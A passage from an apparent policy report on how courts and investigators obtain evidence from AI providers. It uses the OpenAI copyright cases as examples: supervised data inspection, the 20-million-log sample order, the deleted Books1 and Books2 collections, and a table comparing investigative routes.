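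OpenAI let the plaintiffs search its training data under supervision. In a related California case, the two sides agreed in 2024 on rules for inspections at OpenAI's San Francisco office. Authors' representatives could use a secured computer with no internet connection and take away limited notes, but had to leave phones and cameras outside. In New York, OpenAI set up two virtual machines, which are simulated computers on its own systems, for the *Times* and the *Daily News*.

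In November 2024, the publishers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased the search results stored on one of the machines, after the publishers' lawyers and experts had spent more than 150 hours searching. OpenAI recovered most of the files but not their names or folders, so the publishers couldn't use them to show where their articles had gone into the models. The publishers said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate. OpenAI blamed a change of settings that the publishers had requested, and denied that any files were lost.

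Supervised inspection can show which data a developer used. It is slow and very expensive, but it lets inspectors see the text itself. Inspectors who store their results on the provider's machines can lose them by accident, so they should be able to deposit an encrypted copy with the court or a custodian every evening.

### Output logs and the 20 million conversations

The plaintiffs in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* needed output logs to find out what responses ChatGPT had given people. In January 2025, they told the court that OpenAI was deleting some of these logs. On 13 May, the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve and set aside all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including conversations that users had asked it to erase (Wang, 2025). The duty to save new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, with some exceptions, but OpenAI had to keep the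 logs it had already set aside.

An order like this can't restore logs a company has already deleted. *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* (Belanger, 2026) reports that the news organisations have since asked for sanctions against OpenAI and want it to retrieve potentially millions of deleted chats.

The two sides also argued over how much of the surviving material OpenAI had to hand over. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of conversations, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). It proposed a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed, but then wanted to produce only those that involved the plaintiffs' work. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that OpenAI offered to search the sample for them itself. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused, and on 5 January 2026 District Judge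 Sidney Stein upheld her decision, rejecting OpenAI's objection about users' privacy. OpenAI had to produce the entire sample (National Law Review, 2026).

An investigator has good reason to insist on the whole sample. A filtered set would have made the plaintiffs depend on OpenAI's search terms, which can miss passages that ChatGPT had reworded. With the whole sample, they can run their own searches and estimate how common something is. For example, if the sample is random and 20 of the 20 million conversations contain a long passage from a newspaper, the true rate is probably between 0.6 and 1.5 per million, or roughly 6,000 to 15,000 cases in every 10 billion stored conversations. The plaintiffs couldn't have got this figure by testing ChatGPT, because their prompts would not be typical of what users ask.

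Once users' identities are removed, an investigator can see in a log that a chatbot gave someone bad medical advice, but cannot find that person and ask whether they followed it. The sample is therefore much better evidence of how widespread a behaviour is than of how widespread the harm is.

### The deleted book collections

OpenAI trained GPT-3 partly on two collections called Books1 and Books2. Its 2020 paper on the model gives their sizes, 12 billion and 55 billion tokens, but doesn't list the books. Writers suing the company say the books came from pirate libraries. OpenAI deleted both collections in 2022, about a year before anyone sued it over copyright, and gave "non-use" as the reason, according to LegalReader.

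The plaintiffs then asked for OpenAI's messages with its lawyers about the deletion. OpenAI at first gave non-use as a reason for the deletion, but later claimed that its reasons were privileged. In November 2025, Wang ruled that this shift had cost the company its right to keep the messages confidential, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang rules v. OpenAI again, holding waived attorney-client privilege* (2025). At a hearing in January 2026, Stein called the company's wavering "not a good look", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026). But on 6 February he reversed Wang's order, finding that OpenAI "did not disclose material protected by the attorney-client privilege", according to MLex's *OpenAI discussions about deleting pirated books deemed privileged by US judge* (2026).

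After that ruling, the authors have only a date and a two-word reason for the deletion, and they cannot see the legal advice. They can still question employees about the facts, but a witness may not remember much about a deletion in 2022. Of the three cases, this is the clearest example of how even a court may be unable to find out who knew what, because the data no longer exists and the most revealing messages are privileged.

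A developer could get into legal trouble for either keeping pirated books or deleting them. ChatGPT Is Eating the World contrasts Wang's order, under which the reasons for deleting the books could be evidence of deliberate infringement, with a ruling in a case against Anthropic. In that case, the judge treated a permanent library of pirated books as a possible infringement in its own right. A logging law would have to address this conflict, perhaps by letting a developer delete the text if it keeps the manifest or lodges a sealed copy that it can't use for training.

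### Comparing records with earlier commitments

The published accounts of the three cases don't mention any fingerprint that the provider had deposited beforehand. If OpenAI had deposited a list of fingerprints for Books1 and Books2, an author could have obtained the same files from a pirate library and looked for matches, even after the deletion.

At OpenAI's offices, Wijk and colleagues had to rely on the company's assurance that it hadn't redacted the transcripts, and they saw no sign that it had. With nightly fingerprints of the files from July, they could have confirmed that nobody had edited them since, but that check would not have detected the agents' false entries.

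Public statements can serve as a weak commitment, since a company can't easily withdraw them. Without the GPT-3 paper, the writers who sued OpenAI might not have known that the Books1 and Books2 datasets existed.

### Which questions need the records

Outside investigators can most easily establish what a system did. Hugging Face had worked out most of this within days, and the people who found EchoLeak could demonstrate it on demand. The questions in the table, about causes and scale, are harder to answer. The last row gives the most that investigators can expect to learn if nobody outside the provider sees the underlying records.

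| Route | Which data? | Which change? | Who knew? | How widespread? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence held by victims and deployers | Only if an output repeats it | The date the behaviour began | Only what they told the provider themselves | A minimum |
| Tests on the same version | Hints, seldom proof | The version at fault, if the earlier one is still available | Nothing | The rate in tests, not in ordinary use |
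| Provider's answers | A description that outsiders can't check | The provider's own explanation | Whatever it chooses to admit | Its own count |
| Earlier commitments | A match, given the exact file and the list of fingerprints | Proof that a change log is unaltered | Proof that a warning existed by a certain date, if someone produces it | Nothing |
| Supervised inspection | Yes, if the data still exists | Yes, with the settings and saved models | Partly; privileged and unwritten discussions stay hidden | Yes, with complete logs or a random sample |
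| **Best result without the records** | A suspicion, or a match for a known file | The version, but not which part of the update | Unverified statements | A minimum |
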